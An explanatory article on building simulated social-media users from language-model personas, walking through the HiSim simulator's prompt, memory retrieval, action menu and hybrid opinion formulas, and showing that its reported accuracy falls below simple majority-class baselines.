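# Simulating Social-Media Users with Language-Model Personas: Prompts, Memory, News and Action Menus

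## How a language model is made to act as a social-media user

A simulated social-media user is a computer program that reads posts and reacts to them roughly as a person might. Since 2022 researchers have built such users out of language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They describe a person to the model in a few sentences, show it some posts, and ask whether that person would post, repost, reply, like or do nothing. A few hundred simulated users who can read each other's posts form a small artificial social network. Researchers use these networks to study how news and opinions spread, and to test changes to a platform before real people use them. It is still an open question whether simulated users behave enough like real ones for either purpose, and the answer depends a good deal on how researchers check.

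A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing until it can assign a probability to every word that might come next in any passage. Software picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the passage, and repeats. The text that a researcher supplies is the prompt, and the text that comes back is the completion. In *Social Simulacra* (2022), Park, Morris and colleagues gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the bare prompt "Write an original social media post:". One completion was a fluent but generic question about the pros and cons of a career in web development. If the prompt first describes a tennis fan or a troll, the completion changes to match. This works because the training text contains a great deal of social media, including posts by trolls.

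### From opinion scores to written posts

Researchers simulated societies long before language models existed. In an agent-based model, many individuals follow simple rules and the researcher watches what pattern emerges. In the classic example, devised by the economist Thomas Schelling in the early 1970s, individuals of two kinds sit on a grid and move whenever too few of their neighbours resemble them. They end up in separate districts, although no rule requires it. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) describes a later maxim of Joshua Epstein's as the touchstone of the method: "if you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence". But growing a pattern isn't enough to explain it. As Larooij and Törnberg point out in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), it shows that one mechanism can produce the pattern, while a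 different one may be at work in the world. Schelling's model, for example, leaves out the banks that refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods of American cities.

Models of opinion usually shrink each person to a single number between −1 (firmly against) and 1 (firmly for). One common rule, as Mou, Wei and Huang set it out in *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (2024), makes person *i* move a little towards person *j*, but only if the two already roughly agree:

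$$a_{i,t+1} = a_{i,t} + \alpha\,(a_{j,t} - a_{i,t}) \quad \text{if } |a_{j,t} - a_{i,t}| < \varepsilon$$

*a* is the opinion score, *t* is the round number, α sets how far people move, and ε sets how much disagreement they tolerate. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, someone at 0.2 who meets someone at 0.4 moves to 0.22. If the other person is at −0.5, they stay at 0.2 because the gap of 0.7 is larger than ε.

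The rule takes little computing power, and it is easy to see why it produces a given result, but it contains no posts. A score of 0.4 might stand for a joke, a court report or a rant, and the simulated user who receives it can't misread it, find it funny or connect it with the day's news unless the modeller writes a further rule for each of those. Larooij and Törnberg note two old complaints about agent-based models, that the people in them are too simple and that the rules often rest on the modeller's hunches instead of data.

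Language models address the first complaint, since nobody has to write out the decision rules. *What People Almost Did* (2026) notes that researchers can even ask the simulated person what it weighed before acting. The second complaint remains, and Larooij and Törnberg expect the problem to get worse. Billions of parameters replace a one-line formula, the same input can give different outputs, and the model may exaggerate the traits of the groups it imitates. Its training data may also describe the events that the simulation is supposed to generate, in which case the model repeats them from memory.

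### The first systems

*Social Simulacra* was a tool for people designing online communities, who tend to discover problems with their rules only after members start misbehaving. The designer typed in the community's goal, its rules and about ten example members. The interface deliberately had no field for race or gender, because earlier research had linked demographic descriptions to stereotyping. GPT-3 expanded the ten members into a thousand, then wrote posts for some of them and replies for others. After each reply, a weighted random draw determined whether the thread continued, up to a limit of eight replies. The members had no memory of earlier threads, and the software, rather than the model, determined who posted and when.

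A year later, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) gave simulated characters continuity in *Generative Agents*, which ran 25 of them in a small video-game town for two game days. The software logged what each character saw and did, retrieved a few relevant entries whenever the character had to act, and periodically had the model draw broader conclusions from the log. It also had the model write daily plans, so that actions that were reasonable individually would also make sense in sequence. Without a plan, given only a description of a student called Klaus and the time of day, the model sent him to lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. With the full system, news could spread between characters. The researchers gave one character the idea of a Valentine's Day party, and by the end 13 of the 25 knew about it and five of the twelve who had heard from others turned up.

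Unlike those characters, the simulated users in *S³* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) were based on real accounts and the real pattern of who followed whom. One dataset, on gender discrimination, had 8,563 users, and another, on nuclear energy, had 17,945. Each simulated user saw messages from the accounts it followed and could forward one, write something new, or stay inactive. The real users had faced the same decision, so the researchers could check the simulated choices against the real ones. The data did not directly give age or gender, so the researchers had a language model infer them for each description. On labelled test data, the model guessed gender correctly 71% of the time and missed age by seven and a half years on average.

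### One turn

Most later simulators combine these pieces into a loop. An "agent" in this literature is one simulated user, which the software runs by repeatedly calling a language model with that user's description and current situation. In each time step, the agents that take a turn go through roughly the following stages.

First the software chooses which agents are active, because real people are not online all day and calls to a model cost money. *SocioVerse2* (2026) reports about 275,000 calls for 19,235 agents over 15 steps, even after grouping similar agents to save calls. *OASIS* (2024), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, gives each agent 24 probabilities of being active, one for each hour of the day, and uses them to select agents at random. In *Knowledge Boundary and Persona Dynamic Shape A Better Social Media Agent* (2024), Zhou, Pang and colleagues instead had the model write each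 agent a timetable, such as browsing from eight to nine every evening, posting on Tuesdays and Saturdays, and liking posts 60% of the time.

Next the software assembles the prompt from five main inputs, all of which appear in HiSim, a simulator built by Mou and colleagues. The persona is the text that tells the model whom to act as. The researcher writes it from a profile, which is a set of facts such as age, politics and past posts. The time places the turn in the day and in the order of events. The news describes an event outside the platform and gives the agents something to discuss. Researchers call it trigger news when they use it to start or steer a discussion. Memory covers what the agent has seen and done before, and must be included because the model retains nothing between calls. The feed lists other users' posts and is how agents influence each other. The action menu follows these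 inputs and lists the fixed set of things the agent may do, with instructions on how to word the choice.

A persona adds information to the prompt but doesn't remove anything the model learned in training, so an agent playing a doctor can still talk at length about contract law. In the 2023 game town, a character described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a book by the economist of the same name. To filter out such knowledge, Zhou and colleagues checked each retrieved fact against a description of what the person ought to know.

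Then the software sends the prompt to the model, usually the same base model for every agent. The model returns text, perhaps a sentence of reasoning followed by something like `like(author="Dana", post_id="41")`. Ordinary code finds the name of the action and the details in the brackets, then updates the platform, in this case by adding one to the like count of post 41. If the agent had written a post, the code would have stored it to appear in other agents' feeds later. Finally, the software saves what the agent saw and did to the agent's memory, and the turn ends.

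Between turns, the agent exists only as database entries. How it behaves on its next turn depends on which entries the software puts back into the prompt and how it words them. This is why *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that seemingly minor decisions, such as how the persona is phrased or where memory is cut off, can dominate the results without being noticed.

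### Why the menu is closed

*Generative Agents* described each character's action in a free sentence, such as one about making espresso for a customer, instead of having the model choose from a menu. The software then needed further calls to the model to work out where in town the action happened and that the coffee machine should now be "brewing coffee". This is fine for a game that people watch, but in a simulated social network the software must be able to execute each choice and the researcher must be able to count it. "Dana wants her followers to know about this" could mean a repost, a repost with a comment or a new post, and these have different effects on who sees what next. With a closed menu, each reply from the model maps onto one change in the database, and the researcher can compare the total number of reposts with the total from a real platform.

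An agent given a menu of actions can still give an unusable answer. HiSim's agents sometimes tried to retweet the news item, although the researchers had stressed that it was news and not a tweet. A menu also loses information. *What People Almost Did* gives the example of two teenagers, one who drafts a post, worries about who will see it and gives up, and one who never thinks of posting. The log records both as "do nothing". A longer menu only partly helps, since OASIS has 21 actions but none for abandoning a draft.

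### Four ways to check a simulation

The easiest check is whether the output looks plausible. For *Social Simulacra*, Park and colleagues chose 50 Reddit communities that had opened after GPT-3's release, so the model could not repeat their threads, and had it regenerate them from their stated goals and rules. Readers shown one real and one generated conversation picked the wrong one as real 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers paid people to write fake threads for the same communities, readers mistook those for real ones only 32% of the time. I take this as a sign that the test measures how closely a conversation resembles a typical forum thread.

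Believability is nonetheless the usual standard. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review by Larooij and Törnberg in which 22 of 35 papers relied mainly on believability. Park and colleagues did not intend their tool to make predictions.

A stricter check is to compare what an agent does with what a particular person did. In *S³*, the agents' decisions to pass on a message or not matched those of the real users 66.2% of the time for gender discrimination and 69.5% for nuclear energy. On a second measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.66 and 0.68, which is only modestly better than guessing.

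Another test is whether the simulated population as a whole matches an observed distribution or trend. *S³* looks far better on this test. Gao and colleagues plotted how many people had heard of an event at each step, and the simulated and real curves correlated at 0.996 and 0.967. Individual mistakes can cancel out in a total, since one agent who wrongly forwards a message offsets another who wrongly keeps quiet. High correlations are also easy to get here, because a running total can only rise, and two curves that rise and then flatten will correlate strongly almost regardless of what produced them. Two standard spreading models that don't use language scored between 0.965 and 0.982 on the same data, and one of them beat *S³* on nuclear energy. Averages can hide other faults too. According to *Bias Cascade* (2026), simulated answers may be close to the human mean but vary too little and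 leave out minority opinions.

The last check, whether an intervention has the same effect on the agents as on people, matters most to anyone who wants to change a platform. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) works through a hypothetical study of a bot that answers the first uncivil message in a thread. Suppose 30% of simulated threads turn into severe harassment without the bot and 8% with it. If the bot never makes a thread worse, it would have prevented severe harassment in 73% of the threads that went bad without it (1 − 0.08/0.30). But only 24% of the threads that stayed civil with the bot would have gone bad without it (1 − 0.70/0.92). These results carry over to real threads only if the 30% and the 8% are close to what would happen there.

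A simulation can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose 100 real people see an article about bus fares, and 20 repost it while 80 do nothing. Simulation A also produces 20 reposts, each with a sensible remark about fares, but it picks the reposters roughly at random, and only four of them correspond to people who really reposted. In simulation B, every agent does nothing. The real platform then adds a notice asking users to open the article before sharing it, and half of the real reposters lose interest.

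| | Reposts before the notice | Agents matching their own person | Reposts after the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20 | – | 10 |
| Simulation A | 20 | 68 of 100 | 20 |
| Simulation B | 0 | 80 of 100 | 0 |

Simulation A gets the total exactly right but is less accurate on individuals than Simulation B, which gives the most common answer every time. Researchers call B's 80% the majority-class baseline, and an accuracy figure means little without it. The notice has no effect in either simulation. In A, every agent's prompt already contained the full text of the article, so asking the agents to open it changed nothing.

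## HiSim: a prompt with profile, time, news, memory and feed

Mou and colleagues built HiSim to simulate how opinion on Twitter changes after an event that starts or revives a social movement. They studied three American movements: MeToo, Black Lives Matter, and the protests over the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights. For each movement they chose two periods of about a week, and for each period they selected 1,000 people who had tweeted about the movement. A language model simulates 300 of them, and the other 700 are represented by opinion scores that a formula updates. An appendix to the paper contains the complete prompt for one turn of one agent, along with the model's reply.

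The agent in the example simulates a real activist, whose account name the researchers masked with asterisks. The example is set on 7 January 2018, the day of the Golden Globes, a film and television awards ceremony. Many guests wore black to support MeToo and Time's Up, two campaigns against sexual harassment and assault.

### What the prompt contains

The prompt begins by stating that the model is using Twitter and might need to react to what it observes. Seven numbered items follow.

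Item 1 is the persona, a paragraph that starts with "You are" and the account name, then switches to the third person. It describes a "highly active and influential activist" who enjoys collecting and sharing ideas, is often the first to do so, and tends to question or dismiss other people's ideas and steer conversations. The rest summarises the account's bio, which expresses support for Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Black Lives Matter and LGBTQ+ rights, and its past retweets, which include criticism of a senator and a suggestion about who should score a film.

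Item 2 is the time, noon on 7 January 2018. Each post in the feed has a timestamp, so the model can work out how old the post is.

Item 3 is the trigger news, a single sentence about the guests in black and their reasons. The researcher chooses its content and can change it partway through a run. According to *SocioVerse2*, which rebuilds HiSim on a newer platform, the *Roe* simulation introduces the ruling at step 0 and a report of arrests at protests at step 11.

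The times in these details don't quite fit together. The real ceremony began at 5 p.m. Los Angeles time, so the news item describes it hours too early, and some posts in the feed, dated the evening before, already praise the guests. A bio that supports Biden and Harris very probably dates from at least two and a half years after the scene, because Harris joined his presidential ticket in August 2020. These errors don't change much here, but a persona that contains later information can give an agent a position that the person had not yet taken, and a study of how quickly people react would need accurate times.

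Item 4, "personal experience", is one sentence about the views the real person had expressed in earlier tweets. The activist leans towards candidates who put human rights first, opposes a national abortion ban and criticises some government actions.

Item 5, "recent memory", comes from the simulation and has five records. Three are replies from other agents, one is another agent's post, and one is a like by the activist.

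Item 6 is the Twitter page, HiSim's name for the feed. It shows five posts with their ID numbers, authors, texts and times. HiSim fills the page with the most recent posts by the agent and the accounts it follows, and one of these five is the activist's own. Item 7 lists notifications, which are replies to the agent, and is empty in the example.

The action menu and some formatting rules follow the seven items, and the prompt ends with a question about what the activist will do next. Mou and colleagues ran every agent on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at zero the model almost always picks the most likely one. Two agents therefore behave differently only because their seven items contain different text.

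### Where the persona comes from

HiSim builds each persona by filling in a template. To find gender, political leaning and account type, the software first searches the bio for fixed patterns, which might match "she/her" or "journalist". If that fails, GPT-3.5 infers the answer. The twelve account types include activist, politician, company and social bot.

Two more blanks describe how active and how influential the person is. The software ranks users by number of tweets for activity and by number of followers for influence, then divides each ranking in the ratio 6:3:1. In a group of 1,000, the 600 users with the fewest tweets become "not active", the next 300 "moderately active" and the top 100 "highly active". Because these labels are relative, someone with 5,000 followers could be highly influential in one dataset and not influential in another with more celebrities.

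The activity label also affects behavior only indirectly, through the prompt. The 300 users run by the model, which HiSim calls core users, each take a turn in every time step, whether they are labeled active or not. A user labeled "not active" therefore stays quiet only if the model does nothing in response to the label, and the label doesn't specify a number of posts per day.

The last trait is a communication role. HiSim uses a scheme from the public relations firm Edelman, with five roles:

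- An idea starter begins conversations and posts original content.
- An amplifier gathers other people's ideas and likes to be the first to retweet them.
- A curator takes up other people's ideas to confirm, question or dismiss them, and so steers the topic.
- A commentator adds detail on subjects that he or she feels strongly about.
- A viewer mostly reads.

The software assigns roles to accounts based on their measured behavior, and each role has a stock description. GPT-3.5 then receives the completed form, the bio and a selection of tweets, and writes a summary. Under its instructions, it can infer preferences and personality but should not repeat the information it was given.

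Even so, the activist's persona repeats a lot. It includes the stock descriptions of the amplifier and the curator almost word for word, one after the other. The list of old retweets is also close to raw data, and it isn't clear how a model playing an activist at an awards ceremony should use a remark about a film score. The persona omits the person's gender, which was on the form.

A model infers some missing profile details and writes the summary, so its inferences become part of the agent. If GPT-3.5 misclassifies a user with a vague bio as conservative, the summary will describe a conservative, and every later prompt will include that description without marking it as a guess. The summary also mixes who the person is with how the person uses Twitter. *From Who They Are to How They Act* (2026) separates these into identity traits and behavioural traits, and adds a running record of the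 agent's latest actions. With that design, a researcher could change the activist from an amplifier to a viewer without changing the activist's politics.

### Writing, retrieving and reflecting on memories

The personal experience in item 4 comes from real tweets posted before the event. Item 5 comes from event memory, which grows during the run. The software stores each record as text and as a vector, a long list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.

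After a few steps there are too many records for one prompt, and the software has to pick. HiSim ranks them by recency, relevance, importance and immediacy. It takes most of this from the game town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, whose scoring formula, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

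Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of hours since the software last retrieved the memory, so it halves in a little under six days. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns when the software first stores the memory. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory's vector and the vector for the current situation, which is high when the two are about the same thing. The software rescales each quantity so that its lowest value among the agent's memories becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights, the αs, to 1.

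Suppose an agent, Dana, has just seen a post about a rise in bus fares. Two hours ago Dana liked a joke about a cat on a train. Two hundred hours ago Dana posted about missing a job interview because the bus was late. Across all of Dana's memories, recency scores range from 0.20 to 1.00, importance from 1 to 9, and relevance from 0.20 to 0.70. Each cell below gives the raw value followed by the rescaled value.

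| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about a cat | 0.99 → 0.99 | 3 → 0.25 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 1.44 |
| Missed interview | 0.37 → 0.21 | 7 → 0.75 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 1.76 |

The interview ranks higher although it is a hundred times older. Without the relevance term, the joke would score 1.24 and the interview 0.96, so Dana would recall a joke about a cat in a discussion of bus fares. Retrieving the interview also resets the time since its last use, so its recency will be close to 1 on the next turn. A memory that Dana has just used is therefore likely to be retrieved again.

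Immediacy, the extra criterion in HiSim, measures how urgently a memory needs a response. If the joke had been a follower's unanswered question, a high immediacy rating could easily have closed the 0.32 gap.

In a simulation about one topic, the rescaling would exaggerate small differences in relevance. If every memory concerns MeToo, relevance might run only from 0.85 to 0.90. Rescaling stretches that range to 0 to 1, so slight differences in wording count for as much as the difference between the cat and the interview.

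Retrieval returns separate incidents, but some questions need a conclusion drawn from many of them. When Park and colleagues asked the student Klaus whom he would choose to spend an hour with, the model picked a dorm neighbour he barely knew, because Klaus ran into him most often. They addressed this by adding reflection. Once the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the software shows the model the latest 100 records and prompts it for three broad questions they could answer. It retrieves memories for each question, has the model draw conclusions, and stores those as new memories. The model chose Maria when it had stored conclusions that Klaus cared about his research and Maria cared about hers. HiSim's agents reflect periodically in the same way, though all five records in the activist's prompt are plain observations.

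This rating is slow. In *GASim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) timed HiSim on 10,000 simulated users over 30 steps. Only 100 of the users ran on a language model, but simulating them took 316 of the 402 minutes. Their faster alternative, also called GASim, links each memory to the ones most similar to it and passes relevance along the links without calling the language model. The same stage takes 19 minutes in GASim.

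GASim calculates the strength of a link between two memories by multiplying their similarity by both of their opinion scores. For two memories with a similarity of 0.7, the link strength is 0.50 if the opinion scores are 0.8 and 0.9, but only 0.007 if both are 0.1. Zhou and colleagues deliberately favored strong opinions because, they argue, these influence people more than neutral experiences do. This is risky if simulated users are already more opinionated than real ones, since neutral memories will seldom reach the prompt.

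### Five functions and their blanks

HiSim's action menu has five functions, which are commands with blanks in brackets. The blanks determine how specific the agent has to be.

`do_nothing()` takes no arguments, and `post(content)` takes the text of a new tweet. `like(author, original_tweet_id)` takes an author and a tweet ID, so the agent has to pick a particular tweet to like. `reply(content, author, original_tweet_id)` takes the same two arguments plus the text of the reply. The prompt also forbids the agent from replying to itself or to anyone who isn't on its page.

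`retweet` has the most blanks to fill in: the author, the ID, the entire text of the original tweet, and a comment, which can be `None`. A plain retweet takes two taps on the real Twitter, but here it is often the longest answer an agent can give. The copied text is redundant, since the ID already identifies the tweet. The agents that tried to retweet the news item were bound to fail because the news has no tweet ID. *From Who They Are to How They Act* handles such errors by resending the prompt until the agent names a post that is on the list.

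The agent must write a line beginning with "Thought" before its action, and the prompt supplies a pattern for each function. The pattern for doing nothing also gives the reason, which is that nothing the agent saw attracted its attention. None of the five patterns fits a person who reads every post with great interest but says nothing, perhaps out of caution.

The menu leaves out many ordinary Twitter actions. An agent can't follow, unfollow or block anyone, and it can't leave. Its connections match those of the real account and stay fixed for the whole run. If it dislikes everything on its page, it can argue or keep quiet, but it will see the same accounts next time. It also can't open links, so it sees only what a tweet says about a shared article.

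HiSim also limits how often agents can act. The prompt allows one function call per turn and a run has 14 time steps, so an agent can act at most 14 times. *SocioVerse2* gives the length of a step as 12 hours, which makes a run one week long, but the timestamps in the Golden Globes prompt are eight hours apart. The 1,000 people in the dataset for the week after the *Roe* ruling produced 59,829 tweets, or about 60 each, which is more than four times as many as an agent could post.

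### Why the activist retweets

The model's reply for the activist has two lines, a thought and an action. The thought is that the solidarity at the Golden Globes fits the agent's "progressive values and interests". The action is `retweet`, with `None` for the comment, `T***x` for the author and 356 for the ID, followed by the full text of the tweet. Tweet 356, the newest post on the page, calls the solidarity at the ceremony inspiring and urges people to keep the conversation going.

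The persona describes someone who shares ideas early, and the simulated user behaved that way. But almost nothing in the prompt could have led it to do anything else.

Memory and feed together hold ten records, but two posts, including tweet 356, appear in both, so only eight are distinct. All of them include the hashtag #MeToo and support the movement. Five of the ten records concern the ceremony, and the other five criticise President Trump for endorsing Roy Moore, a Senate candidate facing accusations of sexual misconduct. Mou and colleagues introduced every subject the activist could see, including the Moore story, which they supplied as background news because people had been discussing it in the real tweets.

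In these conditions, the menu affects little more than how the model expresses support, since a like, a retweet or a friendly reply would each have conveyed the same opinion. To disagree, the model would have had to invent an objection that nobody in the prompt had raised, while playing a person whose bio suggests the opposite view. The example also can't show how much the persona mattered, because the persona, news, memories and feed all favor the same side. A moderate or apolitical persona might also have retweeted tweet 356. Testing this would require giving the same page to a different persona, or giving the activist a page about football.

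Some evidence suggests that the page alone strongly influences language-model agents. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines small wording choices by agents on a shared wiki, such as whether to write "deadline" or "horizon" for the same idea. In 348 cases, an agent made such a choice for the first time when the page favoured one form and the latest thirty uses favoured another. The agent followed the page 72% of the time. The study has no record of what the agents read, and choosing a word is a smaller matter than taking a side. Still, *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reports a similar effect in a setting closer to HiSim's, where a feed led agents' vocabulary to converge.

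GPT-3.5 wrote nearly all of HiSim's feed. After the opening steps, the posts on an agent's page are ones the model wrote while playing other people, so when the agent responds, GPT-3.5 is in effect replying to itself. The posts also sound like the work of one writer. Two of the five on the activist's page, supposedly by different authors, call Trump's endorsement "deeply troubling".

Mou and colleagues measured how similar each agent's posts were to those of the accounts it followed, and found that the similarity tended to rise during the run. They took this as a sign that HiSim reproduces echo chambers, where people on social media mostly see opinions like their own. But agents that share a base model and copy the text in their prompts would produce the same rise even if they had no preference for agreement.

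The researchers also tried to break the pattern in the MeToo simulation. They put opposing opinions into the feed in one run and neutral ones in another, and in a third they encouraged agents to debate under public hashtags. All three reduced the similarity, which ended lowest with opposing opinions, at 0.855, and highest with the hashtags, at 0.896. Toxicity, an automatic rating of how hostile the posts are, was highest with opposing opinions, at 0.143, and lowest with the hashtags, at 0.116. So changing the page changes what the agents write, but these runs can't show whether real users would respond the same way.

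### 300 agents and 700 scores

The 700 ordinary users never write anything, so they can't introduce another point of view. Mou and colleagues reasoned that a small minority of accounts produces most of what people read on Twitter, so only that minority needs a language model. The core users are the 100 participants whose tweets got the most retweets, plus 200 very active accounts from their networks. The ordinary users are a random sample of everyone else who tweeted during the event. Over 14 steps, the model makes 4,200 decisions for the core users, compared with 14,000 if it ran all 1,000 users. Simulating one event cost 20 to 30 dollars.

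Each ordinary user's initial opinion score is based on the real person's tweets. GPT-3.5 judges whether the tweets support or oppose the movement, which sets the score's sign. TextBlob, a simple program that rates how emotional a text is, sets its size. HiSim uses both tools because tone and stance can differ. For example, a tweet that calls Trump's endorsement deeply troubling is negative in tone but supports MeToo.

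The same conversion connects the two halves of the simulation. The software turns whatever a core user writes into a score, because the formula for ordinary users works only on numbers. *SocioVerse2* describes this link using "mirror agents". Each core user has a double among the users represented by scores, and at each step the software replaces the double's opinion with the score of the core user's latest message. Ordinary users then react to the double as they would to any other user. In the Golden Globes example, the activist added no comment to the retweet, so the only tweet text available to score is T's.

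Say the retweet scores 0.60, and an ordinary user stands at 0.35. The simplest of the five formulas that HiSim can use is bounded confidence, the rule described earlier in which people move only towards those who already roughly agree with them. The software picks one such person at random, whoever follows whom. The MeToo settings are the same as in the earlier example, a limit of 0.30 and a rate of 10%, so the ordinary user moves to

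$$0.35 + 0.10 \times (0.60 - 0.35) = 0.375$$

If the two meet again and the activist's score hasn't changed, the gap is 0.225 and the user moves to 0.3975. The steps get smaller each time, and the user approaches 0.60 without reaching it.

How much the retweet changes other users' opinions depends heavily on the formula and its settings. For *Roe*, the same rule has a limit of 0.10 and closes 15% of the gap. The social judgement model, another of the five, adds repulsion, which moves a user away from a message that is very far from their own opinion. Its MeToo settings are a limit of 0.10 for attraction, a threshold of 0.90 for repulsion, and a rate of 15%. The table shows where three ordinary users would end up if each encountered the activist's opinion of 0.60.

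| Starting score | Bounded confidence, MeToo settings | Bounded confidence, *Roe* settings | Social judgement, MeToo settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.555 | 0.5575 | 0.5575 |
| 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.55 |

The opponent at −0.40 either ignores the retweet or hardens against it, depending on settings that the researcher chooses without measuring them on real people. Mou and colleagues tried many combinations on the first period of each movement, kept the one that came closest to the real spread of opinion, and used it for the second period. They searched with formulas alone because hundreds of runs with a language model would have cost too much.

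Of the other three formulas, the Hegselmann–Krause model has each user respond simultaneously to everyone within the limit. In the relative agreement model, influence weakens gradually as views diverge. The Lorenz model includes reinforcement, so two users who agree completely can still push each other towards a more extreme position.

Influence runs only from core users to ordinary ones. Mou and colleagues left out the reverse because they considered it slight. Since the 700 ordinary users can't affect what the agents write, the researchers had to generate the agents' posts only once and could run the formulas on them ten times. But this also means the activist can never face a backlash. Even if all 700 turned against MeToo, the activist's next prompt would show the same friendly page and empty list of notifications.

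HiSim also decides who the core users are before the run starts. Zhou and colleagues object that opinion leaders emerge and fade during a debate, and GASim picks a new set of 100 at every step. It chooses the users whose neighbours hold the most varied opinions, measured by entropy:

$$e = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of neighbours who hold opinion *j*. A neighbourhood divided evenly between two opinions scores 1, and a unanimous one scores 0. This is a strange test of leadership, because it depends on the opinions a user hears rather than the size of the user's audience, but Zhou and colleagues report that the users it selects tend to be influential. The Golden Globes activist, whose page is full of people who agree, would score close to zero, so GASim would probably simulate that account with a formula.

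## How closely HiSim's agents matched real Twitter accounts

Mou and colleagues tested HiSim in two ways. First, they showed each agent the context a real person had responded to, let it make one decision, and compared that decision with what the person did. Then they let the simulation run for 14 steps on its own output and compared the agents' average opinion with the real users' average.

Every result in the 2024 paper comes from a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI now lists as a legacy model. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current models, though most of the problems with the tests would remain with a newer model.

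### Single decisions

The single-turn test compared agents with real users on stance, content and behaviour, using 2,214 decisions from MeToo, 3,595 from *Roe* and 971 from Black Lives Matter. GPT-3.5 labelled the stance of each real and simulated tweet towards the movement as supporting, neutral or opposing. It also sorted the tweets into five content types, such as a call for action or a personal testimony. To test behaviour, the researchers checked whether each agent's choice between posting and retweeting matched the real person's.

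Mou and colleagues published the number of cases in each category but no majority-class baselines, which can be calculated from those counts. In MeToo, for example, 2,166 of the 2,214 tweets support the movement, so a program that always answers "support" would be right 97.8% of the time.

| Accuracy | MeToo | *Roe* | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance, HiSim | 96.8% | 94.3% | 89.9% |
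| Stance, always "support" | 97.8% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Behaviour, HiSim | 73.1% | 66.7% | 78.0% |
| Behaviour, always "retweet" | 80.9% | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| Content, HiSim | 70.1% | 64.2% | 73.5% |
| Content, always "reference to a third party" | 80.9% | 93.5% | 91.3% |

HiSim does worse in all nine comparisons. Mou and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the agents model stances effectively and can distinguish people who write from people who retweet. They report behaviour accuracy of over 72% on all three datasets, but this is true only of the average, since accuracy on *Roe* is 66.7%. *SocioVerse2*, from the same group, reprints the scores two years later, still without baselines.

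The stance test includes only 15 opponents of MeToo, four of Black Lives Matter and 38 in the *Roe* data, too few to establish whether an agent can play an opponent. The labels are also too inaccurate for such small groups. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they agreed with GPT-3.5's stance labels 93% of the time. The 7% error rate is larger than the share of tweets that don't support the movement, which is between 2% and 4%.

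The F1 scores make this lopsidedness visible. For one category, precision is the share of the agents' answers in that category that are right, and recall is the share of the real cases that they found. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each category, giving every category the same weight, however rare it is. A program that always answers "support" on MeToo gets 0.99 for support and 0 for the other two, which averages to 0.33. HiSim scored 0.34. On *Roe* it scored 0.34 against 0.33, and on Black Lives Matter 0.37 against 0.33. Mou and colleagues attribute the low scores to the model's tendency to take a clear side, while real users may just share a link or mention someone.

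HiSim's macro F1 for behaviour was 0.52, 0.47 and 0.58, against 0.45, 0.48 and 0.48 for always retweeting, so it scored higher on two datasets and lower on *Roe*. Roughly how often the agents chose each action can also be calculated from accuracy, F1 and the category sizes, assuming that every answer counted as either a post or a retweet.

| | MeToo | *Roe* | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
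| Original posts by real users | 422 | 233 | 84 |
| Original posts by agents | about 325 | about 1,170 | about 214 |
| Agent posted when the person posted | 18% | 44% | 50% |
| Agent posted when the person retweeted | 14% | 32% | 19% |

In all three datasets, HiSim's agents were more likely to post when the real person had posted, clearly so for Black Lives Matter but only barely for MeToo. In the *Roe* data, however, they wrote five times as many original posts as the people they were imitating. *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?* (2025) found a similar tendency in other models, which tended to choose "quote" over a plain retweet when given no examples.

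### Is the baseline a fair standard?

Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, make a good argument against judging a simulation this way. They point out that a recorded action is a single draw from the things a person might have done. If someone retweets four times out of five, a simulator that chose at random in the same proportions would match the record only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while one that always retweeted would match it 80% of the time. The second simulator would score higher on accuracy even though the first reproduces the person's habit exactly.

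This could explain HiSim's result on MeToo, but not its results on *Roe* and Black Lives Matter. Random choices in the real proportions would match 69.1% of the decisions for MeToo, 87.9% for *Roe* and 84.2% for Black Lives Matter. HiSim scored above that baseline on MeToo (73.1%), but well below it on *Roe* (66.7%) and Black Lives Matter (78.0%). HiSim also gets the proportions wrong, which a realistic simulator should get right even if it can't predict individual decisions.

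### Two scores for the same thing

The content scores mostly repeat the behaviour scores, so they are not much separate evidence. The number of tweets labelled "reference to a third party" exactly matches the number of retweets in each case: 1,792 for MeToo, 3,362 for *Roe* and 887 for Black Lives Matter. The other four content types add up to the number of original posts. It seems that every retweet went into the third-party category and nothing else did, perhaps because a retweet repeats another person's words.

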